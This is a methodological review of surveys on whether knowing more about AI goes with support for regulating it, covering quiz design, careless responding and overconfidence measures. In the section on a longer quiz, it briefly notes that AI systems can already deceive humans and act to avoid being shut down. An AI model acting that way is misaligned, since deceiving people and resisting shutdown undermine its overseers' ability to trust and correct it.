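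A small study of AI has the same difficulty. Denia and Durant (2025), in *Does "distance lend enchantment"?*, held three group discussions in 2023 about deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI. The 12 people who had just finished a course on making and detecting deepfakes were generally positive, and nearly all mentioned both benefits and harms. The 14 visitors to a science museum were ambivalent, and the 13 people recruited around a shopping centre were mostly negative. The course may have made its students more favourable, but many of them had signed up for professional reasons, and people who disliked the technology had little reason to enrol. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure attitudes before the course and assign places at random.

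## What have surveys found about AI knowledge and support for regulating AI?

Few surveys have quizzed people about AI and reported how their scores relate to their views on regulation. In two surveys from late 2025 that did, high scorers favoured restrictions on AI more than low scorers did. The difference was small in one survey and larger in the other. In both, part of the difference may come from how people answered the questions rather than what they knew.

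### The seven-country survey

Lundgren and Tallberg ran their survey online in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Near the start, respondents rated how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. Much later, they took a three-question quiz in which they had to pick out an AI application, an AI company and a feared consequence of AI. About 3,274 of the 14,239 respondents (23%) answered all three questions correctly, which counted as high knowledge.

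After controls, high scorers' support for regulation was 0.257 points higher on the seven-point scale. The standard error is 0.047, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.16 to 0.35. Several other factors in the same regression had much larger coefficients:

| Comparison | Difference in support | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All three quiz questions correct, against fewer | 0.257 | 0.047 |
| High education, against low | 0.661 | 0.073 |
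| High income, against low | 0.623 | 0.068 |
| Aged 65 or over, against 18–34 | 0.601 | 0.079 |
| Sees AI as more of a risk, against more of an opportunity | 0.634 | 0.074 |

The figure for education is less reliable than it looks, because few people with little schooling took part. They made up 3% of the British sample, about 60 people. To compensate, the survey company used weights that counted some British respondents more than 16 times over.

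We can compare the knowledge coefficient with the science surveys by converting it to a correlation. The difference of 0.257 points is about 0.16 standard deviations of support. Knowledge is a two-way split with 23% on one side, so its standard deviation is √(0.23 × 0.77) ≈ 0.42. Multiplying 0.16 by 0.42 gives a correlation of about 0.07, which corresponds to less than half a percent of the variance in support. This is only approximate, because the coefficient already adjusts for education and other factors. Splitting the scores into two groups also weakens the association, so a count of correct answers would probably have shown a slightly stronger one.

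Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which each respondent compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Across all respondents, people were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation, and about 3 points more likely if governments rather than technology firms would write the rules.

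High scorers preferred government rules to company rules more strongly than low scorers did, but the two groups preferred safety to innovation by similar amounts. Knowledge may therefore have more to do with whom people trust to write the rules than with how much they fear AI, since greater fear should also have increased the preference for safety.

This comparison has no controls, so social position could explain part of the difference over who writes the rules. Respondents with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job favoured government rules by about 9 points more than people with none of the three. They also had a weaker preference for safety, but high scorers did not, so high scorers are not simply the same well-off group. The researchers did not preregister the regression or the comparison of high and low scorers, and they describe both as exploratory.

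### What the three questions pick up

Before the survey's quiz, every respondent read short introductions to AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The policing text listed facial recognition in public spaces as an example of AI. The correct answer to the quiz question about an AI application was using face recognition to unlock a smartphone. A person who knew nothing about AI could therefore get this question right by having read the survey carefully.

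Respondents answered the attitude question before they read the introductions, so the introductions can't have influenced their answers. But people who read the introductions carefully had probably read the attitude question carefully too, so the quiz partly measures attention.

The question about a feared consequence has a different weakness. The correct answer was convincing fake videos, and people who follow warnings about AI are more likely to know of this worry than people who follow AI for its business uses. People who hear many warnings also have more reason to want regulation, though the regression removes some of this overlap by controlling for whether people see AI as a risk. A teacher whose pupils hand in essays written by chatbots might also reasonably choose one of the wrong options, falling handwriting skills.

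The question about Anthropic has neither problem, because nothing earlier in the survey mentioned the company and recognising its name doesn't require a view about danger. It would be useful to compare support for regulation between people who got this question right and those who got it wrong, ignoring their other answers. If the difference were about as large as for the whole quiz, the objections to the other two questions would matter less.

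The quiz discouraged guessing by telling respondents in its introduction that many people don't know the answers and by offering "I don't know" on each question. Someone who picks at random among the five options has a 1 in 125 chance of getting all three questions right. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that a person was at least reading the questions, while a lower score could come from ignorance or carelessness.

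### How careless answers can create a link

Many respondents may not have been reading closely. Early in the survey, a long question about news sources included an instruction to ignore the question and tick only radio and TikTok. About 39% of respondents did not follow it, from 28.5% in South Africa to 52.6% in India.

Random errors in a quiz normally weaken its correlation with attitudes, as the formula for attenuation shows. Careless responding, which means answering without reading properly, can do the opposite, because the same people give bad answers to both the quiz and the attitude question. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that knowledge has no connection with support for regulation, and that a fifth of respondents answer everything at random:

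| Invented respondents | Careful | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample | 80% | 20% |
| Average support for regulation (1–7) | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Share with all three answers correct | 29% | 0.8% |

Careless people average 4.0 because that is the middle of the scale. Overall, support averages 5.28 and about 23% get a perfect score, as in the real survey.

Nearly everyone with a perfect score is careful, so this group's average support for regulation is 5.59. Among people without a perfect score, 26% are careless, which lowers that group's average to 5.19. People with perfect scores therefore average 0.40 points higher, even though careful people have the same average support whether or not their scores are perfect. A smaller share of careless people, about 14%, would be enough to produce a gap of 0.257.

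Controlling for education and age would remove this false gap only to the extent that careless respondents are younger or less educated. If the invented figures were accurate, the real link among careful respondents would be slightly negative, because the actual coefficient is smaller than 0.40.

However, respondents who failed the attention check did not necessarily answer at random. A person who skimmed the long introduction and then honestly ticked television and newspapers would also have failed. In China, 31% failed the check, but support for regulation averaged 5.59 with a standard deviation of only 1.00. If more than about 14% of the Chinese respondents had picked at random from the seven options, the standard deviation would have been above 1.00 even if everyone else had given identical answers. Careful people also disagree with one another, so the true share of random answers must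 be well below 14%.

In India, by contrast, more than half of the respondents failed the check, and the standard deviation of 1.97 is almost the 2.0 that purely random answers would produce. Real disagreement could also produce a spread that wide, but carelessness is much more plausible in India than in China. Because the regression compares people within countries and then pools the results, a few countries with many careless respondents could account for much of the coefficient.

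A second version of the regression predicts only whether a person chose one of the three "agree" options. In it, a perfect quiz score multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 1.67, which would raise a 70% chance of agreeing to 80%. A general shift of 0.16 standard deviations would raise it only to about 75%. High scorers may therefore differ more in how rarely they choose the middle of the scale or below than in how strongly they agree. This could happen if many low scorers answered carelessly, or if people who know little about AI often had no opinion about regulating it. The margin of error is wide enough, though, that the difference between the two versions may be due to chance.

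People who called AI "neither an opportunity nor a risk" supported regulation less than both those who saw it as an opportunity and those who saw it as a risk. Either a habit of choosing the middle option or a lack of interest in the subject would produce this result.

Lundgren and Tallberg repeated their experiment using only the 8,631 people who passed the attention check, and the preferences became slightly stronger. The features of each proposal were random and so unrelated to who was paying attention, which means careless answers could only have weakened the experiment's results. Carelessness could have created a link in the regression, however, and the researchers don't report the regression for the same 8,631 people. Repeating it for that group would be a simple test. If the coefficient stayed near 0.257, carelessness would be an unlikely explanation, but a drop close to zero would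 suggest that the quiz had mainly separated people who read the survey from people who didn't.

### A longer quiz about what AI can do

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, published a survey with a much longer quiz. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports answers that 2,000 American adults gave in late September and early October 2025. Respondents judged whether AI could already do various things, such as recommend films, or when it would be able to do them. The polling firm scored 16 of these judgements and divided people into three groups.

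The survey then described "superhuman AI", meaning systems that far exceed the best human performance at nearly all mental tasks, and asked how it should be developed:

| | High score (12–16) | Moderate (8–11) | Low (0–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Develop it never, or only once it is confirmed to be safe and controllable | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Develop it through normal business, or as fast as possible | 13% | 15% | 23% |
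| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop it | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Solving major scientific problems is a good reason to develop it | 69% | 67% | 59% |

The 23-percentage-point gap on the first of these views (72% versus 49%) has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is too large to be due to chance. Across all three groups, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14 between knowledge and caution. That is about twice the correlation in the seven-country survey, although this one doesn't control for other factors.

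For "expert-level AI", which would match skilled human professionals, the report says that 71% of high scorers, 58% of middle scorers and 45% of low scorers took the cautious position. The 71% must be a mistake, because another 20% of high scorers had an ambiguous position and 18% favoured development, which would bring the total to 109%. The overall figure of 57% implies that about 62% of high scorers were cautious, so the gap between high and low scorers would be about 17 points instead of 26.

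Some of the gap comes from low scorers being less likely to take a position. The answers on superhuman AI add up to 98% for high scorers but 92% for low scorers, so about 8% of low scorers were presumably unsure. Leaving out everyone without a position narrows the gap from 23 points to about 20.

Low scorers were also less likely to accept almost any argument for or against AI. On average across the survey's six benefits of superhuman AI, 62% of high scorers and 54% of low scorers called a benefit a good reason to develop it. Across the six risks, 75% of high scorers and 50% of low scorers called a risk a good reason not to develop it. Careless answers would lower both figures for low scorers, because someone choosing at random from the six response options would call an argument a good reason only a third of the time. But carelessness alone doesn't easily explain why the gap is three times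 as large for risks as for benefits.

The quiz's scoring may explain part of that. Respondents got a point each for saying that AI can already deceive humans and that it can already act to prevent itself from being shut down. People who are alarmed about AI have a reason to answer yes even if they have never read about an experiment on either subject. If two people each get 11 of the other answers right, and one also believes out of general distrust that AI can deceive humans, that person scores 12 and joins the high group while the other stays in the moderate group. Bryson Gillette could measure this effect by regrouping respondents without the two questions.

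High scorers were also older and better educated than low scorers. Among high scorers, 47% were at least 55 and 53% had been to college, while 36% of low scorers were under 35 and 78% had no college education. In the seven-country survey, older and better-educated respondents were more supportive of regulation. The gap in support between high and low scorers would therefore probably be smaller among people of the same age and education.

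When asked about specific ways to govern advanced AI, high scorers most often supported regulating it like medicines. Low scorers most often supported slow, heavily regulated development, and an immediate pause until safety is proven ranked second. A pause was not among high scorers' top three approaches, but it may have had as much support among them as among low scorers, since the report ranks these approaches without giving percentages. Among low scorers, 39% also supported unrestricted development. Some may have held this view sincerely, and others may have agreed with whatever the survey proposed.

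### Wanting to use AI

Seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) seem to point the other way. People who knew less about AI were generally keener to use it. In four small polls from the same paper, between 64% and 74% of respondents expected the opposite, and all 36 executives at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at better-informed customers.

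One study compared countries, using data on AI jobs and courses instead of a quiz. In the other six, people took a test of 17 or 25 questions, far longer than the quizzes in opinion polls. In one of these, 234 American undergraduates rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, on a five-point scale from not using it to handing in its work unchanged. Each additional correct answer on the 25-question test was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, a correlation of about −0.23. In three other studies with American and online samples, the correlation ranged from about −0.07 to −0.32.

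Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how AI works may be amazed that it can judge whether a joke is funny, while someone who knows that it matches patterns in data is less impressed. In line with this, people with low scores were more likely to call AI magical and to feel awe at it. The link between knowledge and willingness reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, such as doing calculations, where people with higher scores preferred AI.

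Careless responding could produce the same reversal. Suppose careful respondents prefer a human to judge a joke and a computer to do a calculation. Respondents who click at random will average near the middle of the scale on both questions and score low on the knowledge test. Low scorers will then seem more favorable to AI for jokes and less favorable to it for calculations, even if knowledge makes no difference.

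Some evidence suggests that attention played a part. Among the undergraduates, 42% failed an attention check, and results on the check correlated with test scores at 0.13. The link between knowledge and willingness was strongest (−0.32) in a sample from Lucid, a survey marketplace where other researchers have found falling attention, and weakest (−0.07) in a sample from Prolific. The two studies also asked different questions, so the platforms may not explain the difference. Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because the result for undergraduates remained statistically significant when Tully and colleagues excluded everyone who had failed the check.

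*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalyzes another of the studies, in which 401 people on Mechanical Turk reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the previous six months. The reanalysis suggests a narrower conclusion. It separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the other four kinds, which included image generators and website builders. After controls for demographics, higher AI literacy predicted less use of the other four kinds (a coefficient of −0.377, *p* < 0.001) but did not significantly predict the use of writing assistants (−0.090, *p* = 0.387).

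Inouzhe Valdes concludes that people with lower scores had tried a wider range of less common tools, not that they were more receptive to AI in general. Random answers could also explain this result. A person who clicks at random on a scale from "never" to "weekly" will, on average, report using every tool occasionally, which stands out most for tools that hardly anyone else uses.

Even if the link is real, a person who wants to use AI may also want it regulated, just as most drivers want traffic laws. None of the seven studies measured support for regulation. In the Prolific study, people with low scores were slightly more willing to use AI but also more afraid of what it would do to humanity (the correlation between test scores and fear was about −0.11). Their willingness might make them less likely to support regulation, but their fear might make them more likely to, so the studies don't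 contradict a positive association between knowledge and support for regulation.

### Comparing experts with the public

The clearest evidence that wanting to use AI and wanting rules for it are separate attitudes comes from a survey without a quiz. O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, compared 3,524 American adults with 425 master's students at Georgia Tech who had just finished a graduate course on AI. Both groups answered in April and May 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. On five-point scales, the students' support was higher by:

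- 1.17 points for using AI
- 0.28 points for managing it carefully
- 0.02 points for government regulation, a difference well within the margin of error

Support for government rules thus hardly differed, despite a large gap in enthusiasm for the technology. Within the general public, too, people who expected AI to benefit them or society were much more supportive of using it, but this expectation was only weakly related to their views on regulation. People with higher incomes, office jobs and homes in cities were more supportive of both using and regulating AI.

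The average for regulation in general also doesn't show differences between uses. The students were much more likely than the public to support government regulation of AI in predictive policing and autonomous weapons. Their views varied a lot by application, while the public answered similarly for all of them. Knowledge may matter more for which uses people want regulated than for whether they want regulation at all.

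Comparing experts with the public is a rough substitute for comparing people by quiz score, because the two groups differ in much more than knowledge. In this survey, 81% of the students were men, compared with 49% of the public sample. The students were also younger, richer, more liberal and less wary of new technology in general. If the groups don't differ in their support for regulation, that could mean that knowledge has no effect, or that these other differences cancel out its effect.

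The students were also more attentive than the public. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used four attention checks and classified the least attentive quarter of all respondents as inattentive, which left 86% of the students and 74% of the public. They based their main results on everyone because attention is related to age, gender and education, so dropping people would have made the public sample less representative. When they repeated the analysis without the inattentive respondents, they found only minor differences. Researchers who include a quiz in a survey can also report both versions, so they don't have to choose between careless answers and a skewed sample.

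In this 2021 survey, older Americans were less supportive of government regulation of AI than younger ones, after controlling for other factors. In the seven-country survey from December 2025, people aged 65 and over were the most supportive group. The surveys differ in countries and wording, and Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI "requires regulation" without mentioning the government. Public debate about AI also changed a lot between the surveys. If the association between age and support can reverse, an association between knowledge and support found in one year may not hold in another.

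Other experts can be less supportive of immediate regulation than the public, despite knowing more about AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports on a survey of AI researchers and the American public about possible future systems with feelings or experiences of their own. On a scale where zero is neutral, average support for passing regulation now was 0.81 among the public and −0.09 among researchers.

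One likely reason is the subject, since a researcher who thinks such systems are far away may see little need for a law yet but still want strict rules for existing AI. The two sets of experts also have different interests. Active researchers would have to follow the new rules in their own work, whereas only about 12% of the Georgia Tech students worked directly in AI. Experts' preferences are therefore not a reliable guide to what the public would want if it knew more.

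### The studies side by side

The studies measured knowledge in different ways and asked about support for different things, so their differing results do not necessarily contradict each other. The table groups the results by these two differences.

| Study | Measure of knowledge | Sample | Outcome | People who know more are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lundgren and Tallberg | 3 questions, all correct or not | 14,239 adults, seven countries, 2025 | Agreement that AI requires regulation | slightly more supportive (about 0.07 as a correlation) |
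| Bryson Gillette | 16 judgements of what AI can do | 2,000 US adults, 2025 | Never developing superhuman AI, or only once safe | more supportive (about 0.14, no controls) |
| Tully and colleagues | Tests of 17 or 25 questions | Students and online samples, six studies | Willingness to use AI | mostly less willing (about −0.07 to −0.32 in four studies) |
| O’Shaughnessy and colleagues | Having taken a graduate AI course | 3,524 US adults and 425 students, 2021 | Use of AI | much more supportive (1.17 points of 5) |
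| O’Shaughnessy and colleagues | Same | Same | Government regulation | no different (0.02 points) |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* | Being an AI researcher | About 250 researchers and 370 US adults | Regulating AI with experiences now | less supportive (0.90 points) |

Only the surveys in the top two rows included a knowledge quiz and also measured attitudes to restricting AI. In both, people with higher quiz scores tended to support restrictions more, which counts against the assumption that people want limits on AI because they don't understand it. But the associations are small enough that careless responding, leading questions and differences in age and education could explain much or all of them. Neither survey tested knowledge of existing law, which is the knowledge most relevant to whether new rules are needed.

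The findings on willingness to use AI conflict more sharply, because the tests and the comparison with experts produced opposite results. The Georgia Tech students had chosen to study AI, so their enthusiasm may have come before their knowledge. The tests compared people with ordinary differences in knowledge, most of whom had not chosen to study AI. The questions about use were also mostly about whether people wanted AI for particular personal tasks, such as writing a poem, and a person who doesn't want that help can still support the use of AI in hospitals.

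### Quiz questions without a reported link

Other recent surveys included knowledge questions, but their published results do not show how the answers relate to policy attitudes. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* and asked about hallucinations, false statements that an AI system makes up. About 74% agreed that AI might be wrong even when it gives a definite answer, and 68% disagreed with the statement that AI never makes things up when connected to the internet.

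The report breaks down support for federal funding of AI research by party, age, gender, education, income and attitude to science, but not by these answers. Among people with a four-year degree, 54.5% supported the funding, compared with 35.2% of those with no more than a high school education. Without a breakdown by knowledge, we can't tell whether knowledge of AI explains any of the gap.

A quiz made from these statements would be hard to interpret because every correct answer is also the distrustful one. A person who dislikes AI and knows nothing about it would get full marks by agreeing that it makes mistakes and disagreeing that the internet fixes them. Mixing true and false statements stops people from scoring well by agreeing with everything, but not by distrusting everything. The set would also need some facts that reflect well on AI, such as a task on which it has outperformed people.

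The August 2025 survey that Mishra analysed also has factual questions. Its organisers, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research, focused their analysis on attitudes to AI, while Mishra compared the factual answers by age, education and use of AI. The organisers have made the full data public, so anyone could now compare respondents' factual answers with their attitudes.

The question about how AI systems learn to write is probably the best one for that purpose. Only 39% knew that they learn from huge amounts of text, and the correct answer favors neither side. 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions, so that question would mostly identify the few people who have never heard of chatbots or who weren't reading the questions.

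## Does what people think they know matter more than what they know?

Many AI polls ask people how much they know or have heard about AI but don't test their knowledge. Morning Consult did this in a 2017 poll of 2,200 Americans. Scherer (2017) reported in *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation Though Respondents Admit Limited Knowledge* that 71% supported national regulation of AI, while 48% had seen, read or heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about it. At least 19% (71 + 48 − 100) must therefore have supported regulating AI despite having heard little or nothing about it. Scherer guessed that people more familiar with AI would support regulation less, but the published results didn't break down support by familiarity.

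Self-ratings take a few seconds, and respondents can't look up the answer, but researchers have no correct answer to check them against. A programmer who compares herself with colleagues may say she knows "a little" about AI, while someone who has read two articles may say "a lot". Respondents also decide what counts as knowing about AI, whereas a quiz covers only the facts a researcher chose. A mismatch between the two measures therefore doesn't prove that people misjudge their own knowledge.

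### How closely self-ratings match scores

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, compared the two measures among 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan. The teachers rated themselves on statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices". They also took a multiple-choice test, which asked, for example, when to choose a high "temperature", the setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. Both measures were reliable, with an alpha of 0.89 for the self-ratings and 0.85 for the test, but they hardly agreed:

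| Self-rating | Test: concepts | Test: judging what AI can do | Test: practical and ethical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Use | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Evaluation | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Ethics | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Random measurement error explains little of this, because correcting for it raises the highest correlation from 0.24 to about 0.35 at most. All four self-ratings correlated best with the test's questions on concepts. If teachers had been judging specific skills, each rating should have correlated best with the matching part of the test. The differences between the correlations are small for a sample of this size, but they suggest that teachers were reporting one general impression of themselves.

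When Zhang and colleagues grouped teachers by their self-ratings and scores, a group that overrated itself appeared only among teachers who had received AI training. The results therefore don't clearly support their conclusion that such training goes with fewer extreme mismatches between self-ratings and scores.

Self-ratings matched test scores even less closely among 212 first-year engineering students at the University of Louisville, surveyed in *Incoming Engineering Students' GenAI Literacy* (Das, Thompson and Bego, 2026). Their self-ratings and scores on an 11-question test correlated at 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the test had low reliability (alpha = 0.53). After correction for attenuation, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.10 to 0.32, so these students may have judged their own knowledge no less accurately than the Taiwanese teachers did.

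Students with more experience of generative AI rated themselves higher than the others (0.68 against 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1) but scored lower on the test (0.55 against 0.60). Das and colleagues suggest that frequent use builds confidence without understanding. But only 9 of the 101 students in the high-experience group chose one of the top two experience levels, and most chose "moderate". Some of the self-ratings were also about skill in using AI for daily work, which students can gain without learning the facts on the test.

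Neither sample represents the general public, which probably lowers the correlations. In *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023) found a correlation of 0.47 between self-rated and tested knowledge of science among 2,051 British adults. In a group whose knowledge varied only half as widely, equally accurate self-ratings would correlate with scores at about 0.26. Members of the public may therefore judge their knowledge of AI better than the teachers and students did. On Pew's 2022 quiz, people who had heard a lot about AI scored far higher than people who had heard nothing.

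### Confident opponents of genetically modified food

The best-known evidence that confidence doesn't always match knowledge comes from *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (Fernbach, Light and colleagues, 2019). In the first study, 501 American adults rated their opposition to genetically modified food and their concern about it from 1 to 7, then rated how well they understood it. They also judged 15 textbook statements about science. Stronger opponents said they understood genetically modified food better, but they scored lower on the science statements.

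A second study in three countries used a 10-question quiz and a broader measure of opposition. Five of its 12 questions were about regulating genetically modified products, which makes it the closer of the two to a study of policy attitudes. The published test statistics convert to these correlations:

| Survey | People | Opposition and self-rated knowledge | Opposition and quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
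| Modified food, US, first study | 501 | 0.29 | −0.21 |
| Modified food, US, second study | 540 | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Modified food, France | 500 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| Modified food, Germany | 519 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Climate change, US | 499 | 0.01 | −0.06 |

Even the largest correlation, 0.29, accounts for only 8% or 9% of the variance in opposition. In the United States, self-ratings predicted opposition about as well as quiz scores did. Self-ratings were the better predictor in France and Germany, but Fernbach and colleagues think the quiz results there were false negatives, because an earlier European survey had found correlations of −0.16 and −0.18 in the same countries. For climate change, where "opposition" meant doubting the scientific consensus, neither measure predicted opposition well. The researchers attribute this to politics, since people may follow their party whatever they know.

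Light, Fernbach and three others then tested more issues in five studies, which Dolan (2022) describes in *Science opponents believe their knowledge ranks among the highest*. In the first two, 3,249 Americans recruited online each answered questions about one of seven subjects, including vaccination, nuclear power and evolution. They rated their understanding from "vague" to "thorough" and took a 34-question true-or-false quiz. People who disagreed more with the scientific consensus tended to claim more understanding but score lower on the quiz, though this pattern again did not appear for climate change.

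The quiz covered general science, such as whether all insects have eight legs, while the self-rating was about one subject, so a person who knew a good deal about nuclear power might still score poorly. This is less of a problem for the fourth study, about a future COVID-19 vaccine, because six of its 23 questions were about the disease. In the fifth study, researchers asked 695 people about policies to limit the spread of COVID-19 and found a similar pattern, which remained after they controlled for political identity.

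Fonseca and colleagues found confidence among enthusiasts as well as opponents, while in all of the work above it seems to be a feature of opponents alone. They asked people whether they agreed that claims about the benefits of genetic science are exaggerated and that those in charge of it can't be trusted. People at both ends of the scale rated their understanding of science more highly than people in the middle did, but only the enthusiasts' ratings matched their knowledge scores. Self-ratings correlated with the strength of the two attitudes, in either direction, at 0.30 and 0.24.

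Fernbach's scale couldn't have shown this, because it ran from no opposition to extreme opposition and grouped enthusiasts with people who had no view. The British result may also help explain why other research found the opposite. *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* found that people who thought they knew more were more likely to accept that such food is safe. If confidence is high at both ends, its correlation with support can be positive or negative, depending on how many enthusiasts and opponents are in the sample. But there were few confident opponents in Britain, where only 29 people strongly agreed that the benefits are exaggerated and 47 strongly agreed that those in charge can't be trusted.

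### How a measure of overconfidence can mislead

Researchers often measure overconfidence by subtracting a person's score from their self-rating. In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning found that the people with the lowest scores overestimated themselves most. They argued that people who lack a skill also lack the means to notice it. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* explains that the usual test compares average self-ratings with average scores in each quarter of the group.

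Random guessing can produce this pattern. Suppose everyone guesses their percentile rank without any relation to their score, and the guesses average the 60th percentile. People in the bottom quarter have an average rank of 12.5, so they overestimate themselves by 47.5 points on average. People in the top quarter have an average rank of 87.5, so they underestimate themselves by 27.5. Low scorers then seem worse at judging their own knowledge, even though high scorers' guesses are just as unrelated to their scores.

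The general formula, when both measures have the same variance and correlate at *r*, is:

correlation between score and overconfidence = −√((1 − *r*)/2)

This gives −0.68 for the engineering students' correlation of 0.07 and −0.51 for the British figure of 0.47. So a researcher who reports that low scorers are overconfident may only be restating that the two measures don't agree perfectly.

The pattern can also appear when everyone knows exactly how much they know, if the quiz is unreliable. Suppose its reliability is 0.50. Because of regression to the mean, people who score one standard deviation below average really know only half a standard deviation less than average, and the rest of the gap is bad luck. Their accurate self-ratings will therefore be higher than their scores.

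One remedy is to use some questions to sort people by skill and different questions to calculate their errors, so that bad luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second. *Skill and self-knowledge* did this and still found that people with less skill overestimated themselves more, with correlations of about −0.4 to −0.6. But almost all of this came from differences in performance, and almost none from poorer insight among the less skilled. Separate questions don't remove noise in the self-ratings or the limits of the scale. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) emphasise these limits in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, since someone who scores zero can't underestimate their score. *Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue*, however, objects that other researchers have repeatedly refuted the claim that such artefacts explain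 the whole pattern.

The food studies mostly avoid this problem, because opposition isn't calculated from either knowledge measure and Fernbach and colleagues report each measure separately. Their overconfidence score adds nothing to those two results and could mislead readers if reported alone. In France, overconfidence rose with opposition at least as steeply as in the United States, even though strong French opponents scored barely lower than other people on the knowledge test.

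Shared error is harder to rule out. In the first food study, a high number meant strong opposition on one scale and good understanding on another, so people who tend to choose high numbers would look like confident opponents. On climate change, a high number meant concern about warming, so the same habit would make them look like confident believers. This could explain some of the difference between the two subjects, but not the opponents' low quiz scores, because the quiz mixed true and false statements.

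A safer design puts the self-rating and the quiz score into one regression, which shows whether confidence matters among people with the same score, provided the quiz is reliable. Suppose true knowledge correlates with support at 0.30 and confidence has no effect of its own. If the quiz has a reliability of 0.50 and correlates with self-ratings at 0.47, the regression will give a coefficient of 0.15 for the quiz and 0.13 for the self-rating. Confidence will appear to matter almost as much as knowledge, but only because self-ratings partly reflect knowledge that the quiz did not measure. The 144-country science survey is open to this objection because, although both measures predicted favourable attitudes, its knowledge score was a weak one based on three questions.

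### What self-ratings predict about AI policy

A German telephone survey of 1,506 people in June 2023 asked how well informed about AI they felt, whether they had heard of the European Union's planned AI rules, and whether there should be legal requirements for AI. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed the answers with a Bayesian network, a model that links each answer to the others it depends on most directly and estimates the probabilities. It gives these shares of people who had heard of the EU rules:

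| | Lowest level | Second | Third | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By how well informed people felt | 14% | 20% | 24% | 32% |
| By how interested in AI people were | 7% | 18% | 26% | 40% |

About two-thirds of the people who felt very well informed about AI had not heard of the most important law then planned for it. Interest in AI predicted awareness of the law better than feeling informed did. Nobody checked whether respondents had really heard of the law, so people who like to seem informed could have inflated the awareness figures at the upper end. A pollster can estimate how common such false claims are by also asking about a law that doesn't exist.

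Cremaschi and colleagues report that interest explains 70% of the variance in awareness and feeling informed explains 11.7%. These can't be shares of the variance in people's actual answers. Of all respondents, 22.6% had heard of the rules, which gives a variance of 0.226 × 0.774 ≈ 0.175. If awareness ranges only from 7% to 40% across levels of interest, interest can account for at most 0.028 of that 0.175, or 16%. Feeling informed can account for at most about 4%. The published percentages probably describe variation in the model's predictions, so they are useful for ranking the factors but greatly overstate how well any factor predicts one person's answer.

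Feeling informed was almost unrelated to support for legal requirements. On the published measure, it explained 0.5% of the variation in support, the same as interest. Voting intention explained 13.4%, and recently having seen or heard something about AI in the media explained 12.3%. Among people who had recently seen or heard something, 92% wanted legal requirements, compared with 82% of those who had not. Because 90% of all respondents wanted them, there was little disagreement to explain. A question about a particular rule might have shown larger differences.

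Questions about knowledge thus measure different things depending on their wording. Asking how much people have heard measures exposure, which was associated with quiz scores in Pew's survey and with support for legal requirements in Germany. Asking how well they understand AI measures confidence, which can come from using a chatbot every day. In the German model, interest leads people both to feel informed and to search for information, so a high self-rating may often reflect interest in the subject. A test seems better for predicting what people can do. Das and colleagues cite a study of the 20-question GLAT in which scores predicted students' performance on tasks with generative AI better than self-ratings did.

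Self-ratings may be more useful for predicting how firmly people hold their views, as they were for genetics in Britain. Pollsters can't detect this in an AI poll if they ask only whether people support or oppose a rule. They would also have to ask how strongly people feel, and ideally ask the same people the same question again some months later.

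## What does a weak or mixed association mean?

Suppose an analyst surveys 1,000 people and finds that quiz scores correlate at 0.05 with support for an AI law. Knowledge then explains about a quarter of 1% of the variance in support. Knowing more may make no difference to support, but several other situations can produce the same correlation, and more than one can apply at once.

| Possible explanation | Check |
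|---|---|
| Chance | Margin of error and an equivalence test |
| Random error in the measures | Reliability of both, or a longer quiz for some respondents |
| Too little variation | Spread of quiz scores and of support |
| A curved relation | Average support at each quiz score |
| Opposite links in different groups | Correlation within each group |
| Confounders or unsuitable controls | Results with and without each control |
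| Values, trust or interests that settle the matter | Measures of these alongside the quiz |

### Chance

For a weak correlation, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of respondents. With 1,000 people that is 0.06, so if the observed correlation is 0.05, the true one could be anywhere from about −0.01 to 0.11. This range includes zero, so the result is "not significant", but it also includes 0.10. With 1,000 respondents, an analyst would miss a true correlation of 0.05 about two times in three, and would need about 3,100 to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

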